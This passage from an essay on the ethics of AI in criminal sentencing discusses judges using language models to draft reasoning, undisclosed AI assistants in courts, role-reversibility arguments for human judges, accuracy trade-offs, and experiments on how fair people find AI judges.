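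*How do judges use large language models?* (Liu and Li, 2025) describes a practice in Shenzhen that separates the decision from the reasons. Judges decide first, have the model generate reasoning to support the decision, and then revise the text. A careful judge might discover while revising that the argument is weak and change her mind, but a hurried one could send the defendant a fluent answer to points she had never considered. That would be less of a reply than a shorter answer from a terse judge who had considered them.

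He may not know this has happened. Mihalovich and Johnson (2026) reported in *Jueces de California están probando un nuevo asistente judicial con inteligencia artificial* that judges in California were testing an AI assistant in June 2026, and that people in court would not know whether it was reviewing their case. Courts could fix this by disclosing what the assistant did. A defendant could then ask the judge whether she agreed with its reasoning and why, though disclosure would not make the system answerable for the sentence.

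### A judge who could stand in the dock

In 2019, Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson defended human judgment with an argument that does not depend on humans being more accurate than machines. They argue that in a democracy, the people who make certain decisions should also be open to the effects of such decisions, a condition they call role-reversibility. A juror who convicts a neighbour knows that she could one day be on trial before that neighbour, and the defendant can see the verdict as something that equals do to one another. A machine can't go to prison, so it can't meet this condition, however good its verdicts are.

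The jury is their main example, and the argument is harder to apply to a professional judge. A well-paid judge of 60 could in principle be convicted of stealing power tools, but she has little reason to fear being sentenced for it. The possibility may still matter, because she can lose her liberty and knows what it would mean to be away from her children, while a system has only descriptions of this. But that knowledge doesn't guarantee mercy. Judges have imposed very severe sentences even though they could go to prison themselves.

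A defender of machines could also argue that reversibility lies with the legislators who adopt a sentencing system and the voters who elect them, since they are subject to its results if they commit crimes. That makes the system something citizens impose on themselves, like any other criminal law. This is a fair reply to the charge that machines would rule over people. But Brennan-Marquez and Henderson think judgment requires someone who considers the young man's case while exposed to the same fate, and the system still gives him no such person.

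### The cost of insisting on a human

Thomsen argues that courts have a moral reason to use whichever method comes closest to the just sentence, and should use it if everything else is equal. Supporters of the hearing claim are in effect denying that everything else is equal, so they have to explain how much injustice they would accept to have a human judge.

Suppose judges gave thieves sentences that were on average two months longer than the thieves deserved, while a system's sentences were right on average. If judges sentenced 1,000 thieves, the thieves would together serve about 167 more years than they deserved. Many of them would presumably prefer a shorter sentence to being heard by a judge.

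Since the court owes the hearing to the defendant, it could let him choose between a hearing before a judge and a sentence from the system. But if the system were usually more lenient, defendants who wanted to be heard would usually have to spend longer in prison. Plea bargaining creates similar pressure, because people give up a trial to avoid a heavier sentence.

It is also hard to know when a system is good enough for the question to arise. The philosopher Jesper Ryberg argued in 2024 that nobody yet has a morally plausible and usable standard for measuring how well sentencing algorithms perform. One system might give ten people sentences that are a month too long, while another gives one person a sentence that is ten months too long. The total error is the same, but few people would think the two equally bad, and comparing them is harder still if some sentences are too short. The studies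 that measure how far a model's sentences are from the average judge's do not settle how to weigh these errors.

Thomsen's proposal still leaves room for a hearing, because a judge would have to enter the mitigating facts. Someone would therefore have to listen to the young man before the machine could calculate anything. Language models weaken this safeguard because they can extract such facts from a file themselves. Thomsen also warns that a government could misuse an automated system where voters and politicians favour harsh punishment. He concludes that it may be better not to adopt one, even though it would be desirable in theory.

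### How people react to decisions by machine

Experiments can test whether people believe the hearing claim, but not whether it is true. In 2018, Reuben Binns and colleagues asked people about computer decisions on matters such as loans and car insurance. One participant's complaint, "It's reducing a human being to a percentage", became the paper's title. Participants who compared several styles of explanation found decisions less fair when the explanation cited a similar past case. When each participant saw only one style, the style made little difference. The first result resembles Loomis's complaint about data on other people, but none of the scenarios involved prison.

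*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), by Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia, reports two experiments in which members of the public rated proceedings before a human judge as fairer than those before an AI judge. The gap narrowed when the AI judge held a hearing and gave a decision that people could interpret. In some comparisons, people thought an AI proceeding with those features was as fair as a human judge's proceeding without them.

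The reasons for the gap weaken the hearing claim, because it seemed to come more from doubts about whether the AI judge would be accurate and thorough than from a belief that it would deny people a voice or fail to understand them. If so, much of the public's resistance could fade as systems improve. But the participants were rating imagined proceedings, and a defendant facing prison might care more about who was listening. A court could also make defendants feel heard by giving a machine a patient manner, without letting anything they said affect the sentence.
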